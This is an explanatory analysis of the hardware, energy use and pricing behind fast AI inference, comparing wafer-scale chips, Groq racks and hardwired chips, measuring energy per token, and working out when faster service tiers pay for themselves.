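Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps it whole and uses half its area for SRAM. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the bare wafer costs about $20,000, but a complete system contains around $450,000 of parts because it has to deliver 25 kilowatts to one piece of silicon and remove the resulting heat. It also reports that data leaves the wafer at only 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the rate at which a single Blackwell GPU sends data to other GPUs.

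That slow link rules out splitting each layer across wafers, since the wafers would have to exchange results at every layer. Instead, each wafer holds a few whole layers, and an agent's token passes through the wafers in turn. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model but doesn't make the agent faster. It also brings back a form of batching, because while one token is on the third wafer, the others sit idle unless they are processing other agents' tokens. Keeping all 16 wafers busy takes at least 16 groups of requests at once, and each request's KV cache takes up some of the same scarce memory.

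The wafer's clearest disadvantage is its small memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 Cerebras systems cost as much as five racks of GB300 chips. The racks hold about 100 terabytes in total, compared with about 1 terabyte for the wafers. Xie and colleagues also recorded some 432,000 requests from coding agents. Almost half had more than 128,000 tokens of context, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May.

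For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the same analysts calculate that a buyer would need about 20 wafers to offer a million tokens of context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The larger system would cost more than $20 million. If all 256 agents wrote 750 tokens per second around the clock, the purchase price spread over four years would be about 83 cents per million tokens. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, and demand falls at night, so the cost could easily be several times higher. Even then, the hardware would be a small part of a price like $50 per million tokens, and the larger obstacle is having to spend the $20 million up front.

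OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the main test of the design on a leading model. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the weights stay in SRAM and tokens pass through layers spread over several wafers. The 750 tokens per second is the two companies' own figure for the maximum speed, and OpenAI began with a limited preview because capacity was short. It now also lists Ultrafast for the later GPT-6.1 Sol. A much smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, reaches 2,000 tokens per second on the same hardware. In May, Xie and colleagues had predicted less than 1,000 tokens per second for any model with over a trillion weights and a long context. In August, they expected OpenAI to limit Sol's context to 256,000 tokens instead of a million to save memory.

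Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, uses the same wafer at twice the clock rate. Each wafer draws slightly less than twice the power, whereas it would draw eight times as much if energy per operation rose with the square of clock speed. The voltage can hardly have changed, so heat and power delivery probably limited the older system. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports the company's result of more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. Cerebras advertises this as up to 30 times the speed of GPUs, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the claim covers one model and that Cerebras doesn't name the GPU systems. Cerebras also promises over 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 50 trillion weights, far larger than any it has shown running.

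The faster clock does not increase memory capacity. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and the wafer's memory grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes in its last full generation. Holding larger models will take more wafers, or a second wafer bonded on top.

#### Nvidia's Groq racks

Nvidia's LPX system puts 256 Groq chips in one rack, with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM. Each chip has 96 links to others, so unlike the wafers, the chips can share the work of a single layer. Sharing a layer can be slowed by the delay in starting each exchange of data, which severely limits GPUs. On most systems, a chip has to request data, wait for confirmation and compete with other traffic. Nvidia avoids this by planning the whole computation in advance, down to the clock tick on which each piece of data leaves one chip and arrives at the next. A chip can send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is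 still calculating the rest.

The best independent measurement of any of these systems is for LPX. Artificial Analysis tested it on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and Nvidia published the results. The median speed was 3,382 tokens per second with 10,000 tokens of context and about the same, 3,431, with 100,000. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* puts this at about four times the speed of the nearest competitor. The test ran on a machine in Nvidia's own data centre, so it shows what the hardware can do more than what a paying customer would get when demand is high.

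Few agents can run at that speed at once. One rack can generate 11,000 tokens per second on the same model, according to ServeTheHome's report on Nvidia's presentation at the Hot Chips conference. If that is the total for the rack, its 256 chips can serve only about three agents at full speed.

A model with a trillion weights would also fill about four racks at 4-bit precision, before any KV cache. Nvidia therefore pairs LPX with ordinary GPUs. The GPUs store the KV cache and handle attention, while the Groq chips hold the expert weights and do the rest of each layer. For a model with 2 trillion weights at 400 tokens per second, Nvidia projects up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt as on its GB200 racks. GB200 racks can serve hardly anyone at that speed, so the advantage would be much smaller at 50 tokens per second. In another arrangement, the Groq chips run only a draft model and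 the GPUs check the tokens it drafts, so only those tokens have to cross between the racks.

A company that buys dedicated chips of either kind is committed to its forecast of demand. As Shan and colleagues argue, if it buys too many fast machines, it leaves capital idle, and if it buys too few, it turns away its best-paying customers. A company using GPUs can correct the mistake in software the same day.

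### Models built into the circuit

The HC1 chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas doesn't need to read weights, because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are built into its wiring. It writes close to 17,000 tokens per second for one user, more than 3,000 times as fast as a person reads non-fiction. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power.

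The speed is the manufacturer's figure, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator. There is a public demo, though, and *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) reports that it runs so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot.

Some of the gain comes from sacrificing quality. HC1 stores its weights as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit values, which Taalas describes as aggressive. Customers can set the context length and add small sets of extra weights to adjust the model's behaviour, but they can't replace the model, which was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026.

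To put a new model on its chip, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and needs about two months to prepare the design for the factory, according to SiliconANGLE. That is still slow compared with how quickly new models arrive. OpenAI previewed Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol on August 13 and offered it for GPT-6 Astra by October 1. A company that began designing a hardwired Sol chip when the preview came out would not have finished the design by the time Ultrafast was available for Astra.

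Model size is the harder problem. The next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 of these chips, each wired differently, and they would have to exchange results like any other group of chips.

AMD has nevertheless bought Taalas and plans to install Taalas's chips beside its own GPUs. The chips would be well suited to drafting. A small model hardwired into one could guess tokens for a large model on the GPUs. Because the large model checks every guess, an outdated draft model would slow generation somewhat without reducing quality.

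## Energy per token at different speeds

Operators can trade speed against energy by changing the GPU's clock rate or power limit, or by changing how many agents share a forward pass (the batch size) and how many GPUs share the model. In recent measurements, a lower clock rate saved up to a third of the energy and barely slowed the agent. Batch size changed the energy per token far more, by factors of 3 to 47.

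### Lowering the clock rate

In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), Ma, Afzal and colleagues ran five models of about 4 billion weights each on an Nvidia H200, a GPU rated at 700 watts. They used the open-source serving program vLLM, set the GPU's clock at five rates from 390 to 1,980 megahertz, and left the memory at its normal speed. For outputs of up to 4,000 tokens, lowering the clock cut energy per token by 20 to 32%. At 780 megahertz, less than half the top rate, throughput on 1,000-token outputs fell by about 1% or less in all but one case, where it fell by 4%.

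Clock speed matters so little because the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. An H200 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With 16-bit weights, a batch of b agents needs about b operations for each byte of weights, so a lone agent uses half a percent of the arithmetic capacity. At 390 megahertz the chip can still do about 41 operations per byte, which in principle is enough for a batch of 32.

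This slack shrinks as the batch grows. Cutting the clock speed to a fifth also cuts the critical batch size to a fifth, so an operator who has already filled the arithmetic units with other agents' work can't slow them down without losing throughput. Long outputs also reduce the slack. In large batches with outputs of 16,000 tokens or more, the models with ordinary attention needed a clock speed of 1,590 megahertz to stay within 5% of full throughput, and the saving dropped below 10%.

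Ma and colleagues also ran vLLM in a mode that leaves the GPU idle more than half the time, while the CPU prepares the next kernel. Lowering the GPU's clock speed makes each kernel take longer, but the extra time shortens these idle gaps. Well-tuned software has shorter gaps, so lowering the clock speed would probably save less energy before agents started to slow down.

Even the 32% saving is much smaller than the formulas for transistors predict. If power rose with the cube of the clock rate, as *GreenLLM* (2025) assumes, running a chip at a fifth of the clock rate would cut its power by a factor of 125. Ma and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.5. If the part of the power that depends on the clock fell at least fivefold, it was only about a third to two fifths of the total. The rest, which includes memory and leakage, stayed the same.

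In *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025) tested a much wider range of clock rates on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. They gave five models 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and sampled the GPU's power every 10 milliseconds. The table shows their results when the GPU processed one request at a time.

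| Model | Energy at 2,842 MHz | Energy at 180 MHz | Saving | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.92 J | 1.69 J | 42% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.19 J | 2.52 J | 40% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 J | 3.61 J | 42% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.32 J | 4.91 J | 41% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.97 J | 11.74 J | 44% | 0.3% |

The paper gives these figures as joules per query, but they look more like joules per token. Twenty-one joules would run a 600-watt card like this one for 35 milliseconds, about long enough to read the largest model's 64 gigabytes of weights once. But half of the datasets called for answers of up to 100 tokens.

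There is also reason to doubt that the GPU ran at 180 megahertz. Generation speed changed by less than 1%, as expected if memory limits it. But processing a batch of long prompts keeps the arithmetic units busy, so a clock 16 times slower should have made that step many times slower. With eight requests at a time, the largest model took only 0.5% longer to process the prompts. At 960 megahertz, the same model answered single requests 36.5% faster than at the top clock rate, which is equally hard to explain. The study's results support Ma and colleagues' finding that a slower clock barely slows generation, but its exact savings are less reliable.

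In tests of Qwen3-14B on Nvidia's A100, *GreenLLM* found that slowing the chip's clock reduces energy use at first, but slowing it too far increases energy use again. The clock rate that used the least energy was different for reading prompts than for writing output, so an operator who runs the two tasks on separate chips could save energy by setting a different clock rate for each.

### Power caps

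Many data centres cap a GPU's power instead of fixing its clock. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the cap had almost no effect with a lone agent because the chip needed less power than the cap allowed. The H200 drew 150 to 215 watts whether the cap was 280 watts or 700, and throughput varied by less than 2%.

Power caps took effect only when the GPU generated long outputs for a large batch. The models with ordinary attention then drew close to the full 700 watts, and a 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%. If the worst-affected run had been drawing 700 watts before the cap, it then took 1.8 times as long per token and used about 29% less energy per token. Capping a busy GPU can therefore save energy, but the saving is small for the speed lost.

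### Batch size

Ma and colleagues cut energy per token more than 20-fold by increasing the batch size from 1 request to 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a 43- to 47-fold reduction on a single H100 when the batch size rises from 1 to 64.

That second result also implies that each request kept at least two thirds of its speed. Energy per token is the GPU's power divided by its throughput, so it would have fallen by a factor of 64 if 64 requests had each run at full speed and the power had stayed the same. A GPU draws at least as much power with 64 requests as with one, so a larger slowdown would have made the energy saving smaller than the one reported. An operator can thus save about 98% of the energy per token by giving up at most a third of an agent's speed.

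Larger models gain less from batching on average. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared seven configurations on eight H100s, first under a normal heavy load and then with one request at a time. In the second case, energy per token averaged 6.6 times as much, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times, because throughput fell by a factor of 11 but power fell by a factor of only 1.5. A single request used 9.8 joules per token on a model with 12 billion active weights and 33 joules on a dense model with 70 billion.

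The widest set of measurements comes from the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. The researchers waited until each batch was full, then divided the GPUs' energy use by the number of tokens generated. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with 128 conversations at once and 0.151 joules with 512. When the same model worked through hard science questions, its answers were 11 times as long, their KV caches filled the memory at a batch of 128, and each token took 0.312 joules.

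Long agent sessions would have the same problem, since they take up even more memory. Chung and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit on eight B200s. Agents on that system would need GPUs with more memory to save more energy by running more slowly.

Some published energy figures don't account for batching. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) criticises Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, for testing every model with a batch size of one. Going by the results above, such a score could be 3 to 47 times too high for a busy service. Measurements of GPUs alone, by contrast, understate total energy use. According to Chung and colleagues, AI chips use 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so the total is 1.4 to 2 times the GPU figure.

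### Using more GPUs

Spreading a model over more GPUs usually makes an agent faster but less energy-efficient. In B200 tests by Chung and colleagues, adding GPUs without changing the batch size raised energy per token in every case and cut the delay in 81% of cases.

Extra GPUs can save energy if they make room for a larger batch. A single H100 could run OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B for at most 64 users at once, because the model filled most of the GPU's memory. Two H100s could serve 2,048 users and, at their best setting, used 68% less energy per token.

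Energy use also depends on how the operator divides the model between GPUs. *EnergyLens* (2026) found that giving each GPU different layers made the model Mistral-7B no faster but substantially reduced its energy use, because each GPU could drop into a lower-power state while the other worked. Splitting every layer between the GPUs kept both busy.

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 is another common way to speed it up, but this can increase energy per token at the small batch sizes that fast agents need. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit weights raised energy per token by a median of 30% in batches of 8 to 16 requests and lowered it by a median of 11% in batches of 65 to 256. The increase is partly due to the extra work of converting the numbers on the chip.

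### Throughput per megawatt

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that compares the speed each user gets with the throughput of the whole system. It reports throughput per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* explains that this counts all the power a data centre has to set aside for the chips, including cooling and losses in power delivery. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so dividing a million by this figure gives joules per token. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against mixing such figures with readings from the chips, which leave out the rest of the facility.

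In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the throughput of one GPU configuration falls from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU when the speed for each user rises from 25 to 260 tokens per second. The data centre sets aside the same power for the GPU in both cases, so **a tenfold rise in serial speed multiplies the energy per token by about 30**. On average over this range, each doubling of speed multiplies the energy per token by 2.7.

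The electricity actually used would rise somewhat less, because a GPU draws less power when it runs a small batch. If power fell by a factor of 1.5, as it did in the tests on eight H100s, each fast token would take about 20 times as much energy as a slow one.

Energy per token rises more steeply at higher speeds. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives figures for DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the GB300, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The table converts them into energy per token and the number of agents that one megawatt can support. The GB300 row is based on the paper's statement that Rubin's throughput per megawatt is 5.4 times the GB300's at that speed.

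| Rack | Tokens/s per agent | Tokens/s per megawatt | Energy per token | Agents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 300 | 17,900 | 56 J | 60 |
| Vera Rubin | 300 | 96,446 | 10.4 J | 321 |
| Vera Rubin | 350 | 70,703 | 14.1 J | 202 |

On Rubin, increasing speed by 17%, from 300 to 350 tokens per second, raises energy per token by 36%. Energy per token therefore rises with about the square of speed in this range, compared with roughly the 1.4 power over the tenfold range of the earlier configuration. Of the older racks, GB200 has no working configuration above 250 tokens per second, and GB300 has none above 300.

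Rubin's advantage over GB300 is smaller at lower speeds. Up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt, and around 200 it produces about four times as many. Between 100 and 300 tokens per second, energy per token therefore rises 2.7 times as much on GB300 as on Rubin. Newer hardware reduces energy per token at all speeds, but proportionally most for fast agents.

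The Rubin figures come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. CoreWeave and Nvidia advertised a tenfold gain over GB200 at about 150 tokens per second, but they used GB200 results from 2025. SemiAnalysis compared Rubin with its own GB200 results from July 2026, after a year of software improvements, and found much smaller gains.

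Short, single questions also don't represent agents' work well. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays recordings of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while its tools run. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes 393 such recordings. In the paper's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

Nvidia reports that, at 160 tokens per second per user, Rubin delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as GB300 on this workload. Nvidia made the measurement itself and published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. The ratio may be so large partly because GB300 was close to its top speed, which is how Ibarra and colleagues explain the 5.4-fold gap at 300 tokens per second.

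Nvidia claims that GB300 is about 80 times as efficient as the older H200 on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor the developers of vLLM had concentrated on tuning H200-generation chips for that model. Still, independent tests confirm that the gains between generations can be very large. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found up to a 55-fold difference between GB200 racks and H100s at 75 tokens per second per user, more than the 30-fold gain Nvidia promised in 2024.

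### Electricity's share of the cost

Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of DeepSeek R1 on Rubin, including the hardware, the data centre and the electricity, at $4.18 per million tokens at 350 tokens per second. A megawatt of Rubin chips produces 255 million tokens an hour at this speed, so it costs about $1,060 an hour to own and run. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, it makes up 7.5% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because the chips seldom draw all the power set aside for them.

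The result is similar for older chips. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses less than 6 cents of electricity an hour. Adding its share of the electricity used by the rest of the data centre brings this to 8 to 11 cents, which is 4 to 6% of the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for the chip.

These shares are far below one third. If energy per operation rises with the square of the clock rate, total cost is lowest when energy makes up one third of it, and Rubin's operators would minimize cost by running the chips about 1.8 times as fast. Heat makes that impractical, and a faster clock would not help an agent that is waiting for memory write any faster.

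The cost of the data centre building also depends on power. If it costs $12 million per megawatt to build, and interest and depreciation come to 12% of that a year, the building costs $164 an hour per megawatt. Building and electricity together then make up 23% of the total cost. With this share, the formula gives a clock speed only 19% higher, so the chips may already run fairly close to their cheapest speed. The equivalent share for Bitcoin miners was 63%, because their chips cost much less per watt.

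The electricity bill is therefore a weak reason to run agents slowly if the operator can buy as much power as it wants. Doubling the electricity price would add about 7.5% to the cost of Rubin's fast tokens. These tokens cost more than slow ones mainly because each takes up more of an expensive chip's time.

### When power is scarcer than chips

Many operators can't buy as much power as they want. Quilici and colleagues write that the leading AI companies seem to have unlimited money but struggle to find power, and Chung and colleagues note that new power sources take years to plan and build. For an operator short of power, a megawatt is worth what the operator can earn with it, which may be far more than the electricity costs.

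If tokens generated at 350 per second sell for $10 per million, a megawatt of Rubin chips earns about $2,550 an hour and costs $1,060, leaving a profit of nearly $1,500. An operator with no spare power should be willing to pay up to that much for one more megawatt-hour, on top of the normal $80.

This scarcity value gives agents a reason to run more slowly. It multiplies the cost of fast and slow tokens by the same factor, 2.4 in this example, but adds many more dollars to the fast ones, while the value of the buyer's time stays the same. Suppose the cost per token rises with the 1.45 power of speed, as throughput in the tenfold example implies. Minimising the total cost of tokens and waiting then gives:

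best speed ∝ (value of time / cost of a megawatt-hour)^(1/2.45)

If the cost is 2.4 times as high, the best speed falls by 30%, so a buyer who would have chosen 100 tokens per second chooses 70. Even a severe power shortage therefore slows agents only moderately, as long as somebody is waiting for the results.

On this curve, an operator that runs agents 2.5 times as fast gets 3.8 times fewer tokens per megawatt. If customers would buy every ordinary token the site could produce, fast tokens have to sell for at least 3.8 times the ordinary price for the operator to earn as much. A chip shortage has much the same effect, because fast agents also use more GPU time per token.

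A power shortage is also a reason to lower the clocks and install more GPUs. If the savings of 20 to 32% that Ma and colleagues measured also held for large models, the same power would run 25 to 47% more GPUs, each generating tokens almost as fast as before. The operator would have to plan for the power that GPUs draw in practice instead of their maximum rating. Power caps would keep the site within its limit on the rare occasions when many GPUs are at full load.

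Quilici and colleagues suggest that the slow, high-throughput end of the curve suits batch processing and very long-running agents, because nobody is waiting for each reply. Even at the slowest point of the SemiAnalysis curve that starts at 25 tokens per second, such agents would write nearly five times as fast as a person reads.

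## What customers pay for faster output

Fast agents use more chip time and power per token than slow ones, but customers who rent a model see only the provider's service tiers, each with its own speed and price. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged twice the standard price for their fast modes, and OpenAI charged six times the standard price for Ultrafast.

At those prices, faster output costs little compared with the wages of a programmer waiting for an answer. It costs far more for an agent with a long history, because the faster tiers also raise the price of everything the agent rereads.

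### Prices and speeds by tier

The cheapest tiers charge half price to customers who can wait. With OpenAI's batch service, a customer uploads a file of requests and gets the results within 24 hours, often sooner, according to Classmethod's *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing*. Flex processing costs the same, but the customer sends requests individually, as usual, and accepts slower replies. Sometimes OpenAI lacks capacity and refuses a request without charging for it. OpenAI's *Flex processing* recommends the tier for low-priority work such as testing models, and says customers may have to raise the default ten-minute timeout.

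At the other end, OpenAI's *Flagship models* confirms that Ultrafast output for GPT-6 Astra costs $300 per million tokens, compared with $50 at standard speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's output at $40 for standard speed and $80 for fast mode. The table compares output prices for these tiers and some older ones. Input prices change by the same multiples. The last column is the price multiple divided by the speed multiple.

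| Model and tier | Date | Output price per million tokens | Price multiple | Speed multiple | Price ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, batch | Nov 2026 | $25 | 0.5 | Results within 24 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, flex | Nov 2026 | $25 | 0.5 | Slower, no figure given | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Nov 2026 | $50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | Nov 2026 | $100 | 2 | Up to 2.5 | 0.80 |
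| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Nov 2026 | $300 | 6 | Up to 8 | 0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | Nov 2026 | $80 | 2 | Up to 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | Nov 2026 | $40 | 2 | Up to 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | Nov 2026 | $50 | 2 | Up to 2.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4, priority | Mar 2026 | $30 | 2 | About 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | Feb 2026 | $150 | 6 | Up to 2.5 | 2.40 |

The multiple for Opus 5.5 relies on *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), which puts Fable 5.2 at twice the price of Opus. The multiples for Opus 4.8 come from the software firm Appwrite, and those for GPT-5.4 come from Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026). OpenAI renamed its priority tier "Fast mode" in July 2026.

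A ratio of 1 means the price rises in proportion to speed, so price multiplied by delay stays the same. The recent fast tiers all have ratios of 0.75 to 0.8 if they reach their advertised speeds. If Ultrafast ran at only six times the standard speed, its ratio would be exactly 1. A buyer with α = 1 in Erdil's rule, who would pay 1% more for 1% more speed, would therefore find standard, Fast and Ultrafast about equally attractive.

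In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a 2.5-fold speedup in Opus 4.6's output, and customers had to join a waiting list. With Opus 4.8, the same speedup cost only twice the standard price.

Customers can also get more speed by changing models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 at standard speed and costs 20% less. Price multiplied by delay therefore fell by up to 38% in about two months.

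### When faster output pays for itself

Suppose an agent has to write 20,000 tokens, and the standard tier runs at 50 tokens per second and costs $50 per million tokens. The table below assumes that Fast mode reaches its full 2.5 times the standard speed and Ultrafast reaches six times, somewhat less than its advertised maximum. The last column shows how much an hour of waiting has to cost before it makes sense to upgrade from the tier in the row above.

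| Tier | Tokens/s | Writing time | Cost | Worth it if an hour of waiting costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 400 s | $1 | – |
| Fast | 125 | 160 s | $2 | $15 |
| Ultrafast | 300 | 67 s | $6 | $154 |

Fast mode saves 240 seconds for an extra $1, so the threshold is $15 an hour, the same as for the earlier 10,000-token job. Ultrafast costs another $4 but saves only 93 more seconds, because Fast mode has already removed most of the wait. If Ultrafast ran at eight times the standard speed, it would save 110 seconds more than Fast mode, and its threshold would fall to $131 an hour.

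Someone who values their time at $100 an hour does better with Fast mode than with Ultrafast, because Fast mode provides most of the time saving for a fifth of the extra money. Comparing Ultrafast only with standard speed misses this. Ultrafast saves 333 seconds for an extra $5, so it seems worthwhile if waiting costs more than $54 an hour.

The length of the job makes no difference. If two tiers cost c₁ and c₂ per token and run at speeds s₁ and s₂, the faster one pays when the cost of waiting is more than:

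(c₂ − c₁) / (1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

The threshold depends on the model's price. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra in every tier they share. If Sol ran at the same speeds as Astra, Fast mode would be worth buying for people whose time is worth more than $3 an hour, and Ultrafast for people whose time is worth more than $31 an hour. As models get cheaper, the fastest tier becomes worth buying for more people.

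OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on its newer GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and six times from March. In the example, the lower rate would cut the threshold for Ultrafast from $154 to $39 an hour.

It can be harder to determine who is waiting for an agent than what faster output costs. A programmer watching one agent loses time whenever it is slow, but a programmer who runs ten and always has another to attend to may lose almost nothing when one of them takes four extra minutes. Anthropic lets companies set fast mode to switch off at the start of every session, and recommends this setting for controlling costs where people run several sessions at once.

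### Long histories make speed expensive

The example counts only output, but much of an agent's cost comes from rereading its own history. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of Claude Code work at list rates and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost on Claude Fable 5.

The faster tiers also raise the price of this input, although they mainly speed up output. Anthropic tells customers that fast mode increases output speed rather than shortening the wait for the first token. A customer whose agent reads a lot and writes little therefore pays double for all the tokens, but only a small share of them are processed faster.

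The median figures for a call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions are 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. On GPT-6 Astra at standard speed, a call of this size costs about 14 cents, with about 12 cents for the cached tokens and 1 cent each for the new input and the output. Fast mode doubles the total to 28 cents. If it speeds up only the generation of output, the call takes 1.7 seconds instead of 4.3.

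The agent's operator therefore pays 14 cents to save 2.6 seconds, which makes sense only if waiting costs at least nearly $200 an hour, 13 times the threshold for output alone. Ultrafast would save one more second for another 56 cents, or about $2,000 an hour. Waiting can easily cost that much during an outage at a large company, but it does in few ordinary programming jobs. For an agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning in each call, the threshold would be closer to the one in the earlier example.

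Cheaper caching lowers these thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra charges 40 cents per million cached tokens, compared with $1 for GPT-6 Astra. If speeds stayed the same, Fast mode would be worth its price above about $90 an hour. Anthropic cut its rate from $1 to 25 cents with Fable 5.1 and to 20 cents with Fable 5.2. The Fable 5.1 rate would have halved the cost of paddo's ten days of work.

Switching speeds mid-session is also expensive. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard output, so a customer who turns on fast mode for the first time pays the full fast price for the whole conversation so far. With 119,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, that comes to $1.90, compared with 2.4 cents to read the same history from the standard cache. Later switches can incur part or all of the charge again. An operator therefore can't cheaply speed an agent up whenever someone is watching and slow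 it down when they leave.

### When nobody is waiting

If a delay costs nothing, the cheapest tier is best. OpenAI has begun to offer discounts to customers who accept different lengths of delay. Eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra cost 30% less than standard if the customer allows two hours and 40% less if they allow eight, while batch requests cost 50% less. At the standard price of $40 per million output tokens, 20,000 tokens cost 80 cents. Allowing two hours saves 24 cents, which is worth it only if waiting costs less than 12 cents an hour.

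These tiers suit a single long answer better than an agent, because an agent often needs the result of one call before it can make the next. If an agent makes 50 calls in sequence, each a separate request with a two-hour limit, the job could take 100 hours. With the 24-hour batch limit, it could take 50 days. Most requests would finish sooner, but an operator couldn't plan on it.

Flex avoids this problem because the reply comes back within the original request, but OpenAI is phasing flex out and won't add it to new models. On those models, standard speed may therefore be the cheapest practical choice for agents that make many separate calls.

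A low price also doesn't have to mean slow output. OpenAI gives no tokens-per-second figure for batch or flex. A provider could hold a request in a queue until chips are free at night, then generate the answer at the ordinary speed. An agent on a discounted tier might wait hours for its turn and then write far faster than a person can read.

### Why prices differ from costs

The ratios in the table show what customers pay, which can change independently of the cost of producing fast output. Ultrafast's price on GPT-6.2 will double on 1 March 2027, but the chips and electricity it uses won't suddenly cost twice as much. The fall in Anthropic's price multiple from six to two may reflect better engineering, a smaller profit margin or both.

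Hardware may also account for only a small part of the standard price. Suppose a provider spends $5 to produce a million tokens that it sells for $50. On the SemiAnalysis curve, running 2.5 times as fast takes about 3.8 times as much chip time per token, so a million fast tokens would cost $19 to produce. The provider could sell them for $100 and keep $81, compared with $45 at standard speed.

That helps only a provider with idle chips. If a provider has to turn away ordinary customers to sell fast output at twice the price, each chip earns only about half as much per hour. Software such as TileRT can make fast output cheaper than it is on that curve, so the true figures could be more favourable.

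Both companies have rationed their fast tiers. When OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, it published no price and chose customers by workload and availability, according to its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*. Anthropic sets separate tokens-per-minute limits for fast mode, and customers who want it for Claude Opus 5 must ask their account manager or join a waiting list.

If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some Fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard price. As a rule of thumb, it advises customers already sending a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. A company that starts thousands of fast agents at once in an emergency could exceed this limit, and some of them might then run at standard speed.

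"Up to 2.5 times" is also a maximum. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a 99% target of more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 1.5 times the model's standard speed, which OpenAI's figures for Ultrafast imply is about 54 tokens per second. If a customer paid twice the price and got only the target speed, the ratio of the price multiple to the speed multiple would be 1.3 instead of 0.8. Typical speeds may well be higher than the target, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee any speed for GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode.

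### Which tier agents run on

Agents run at standard speed by default. OpenAI's customers must request Fast mode for a single call or turn it on for a whole project. Anthropic disables fast mode for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables it. Subscribers who use it in Claude Code pay from separate credits, even if they have some of their ordinary allowance left. When they reach the limit on fast output, the software returns to standard speed and price.

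Most agents therefore probably run at standard speed, though defaults are only indirect evidence. Total usage at each speed across all customers would be much more informative. Both companies let customers see this breakdown for their own usage.

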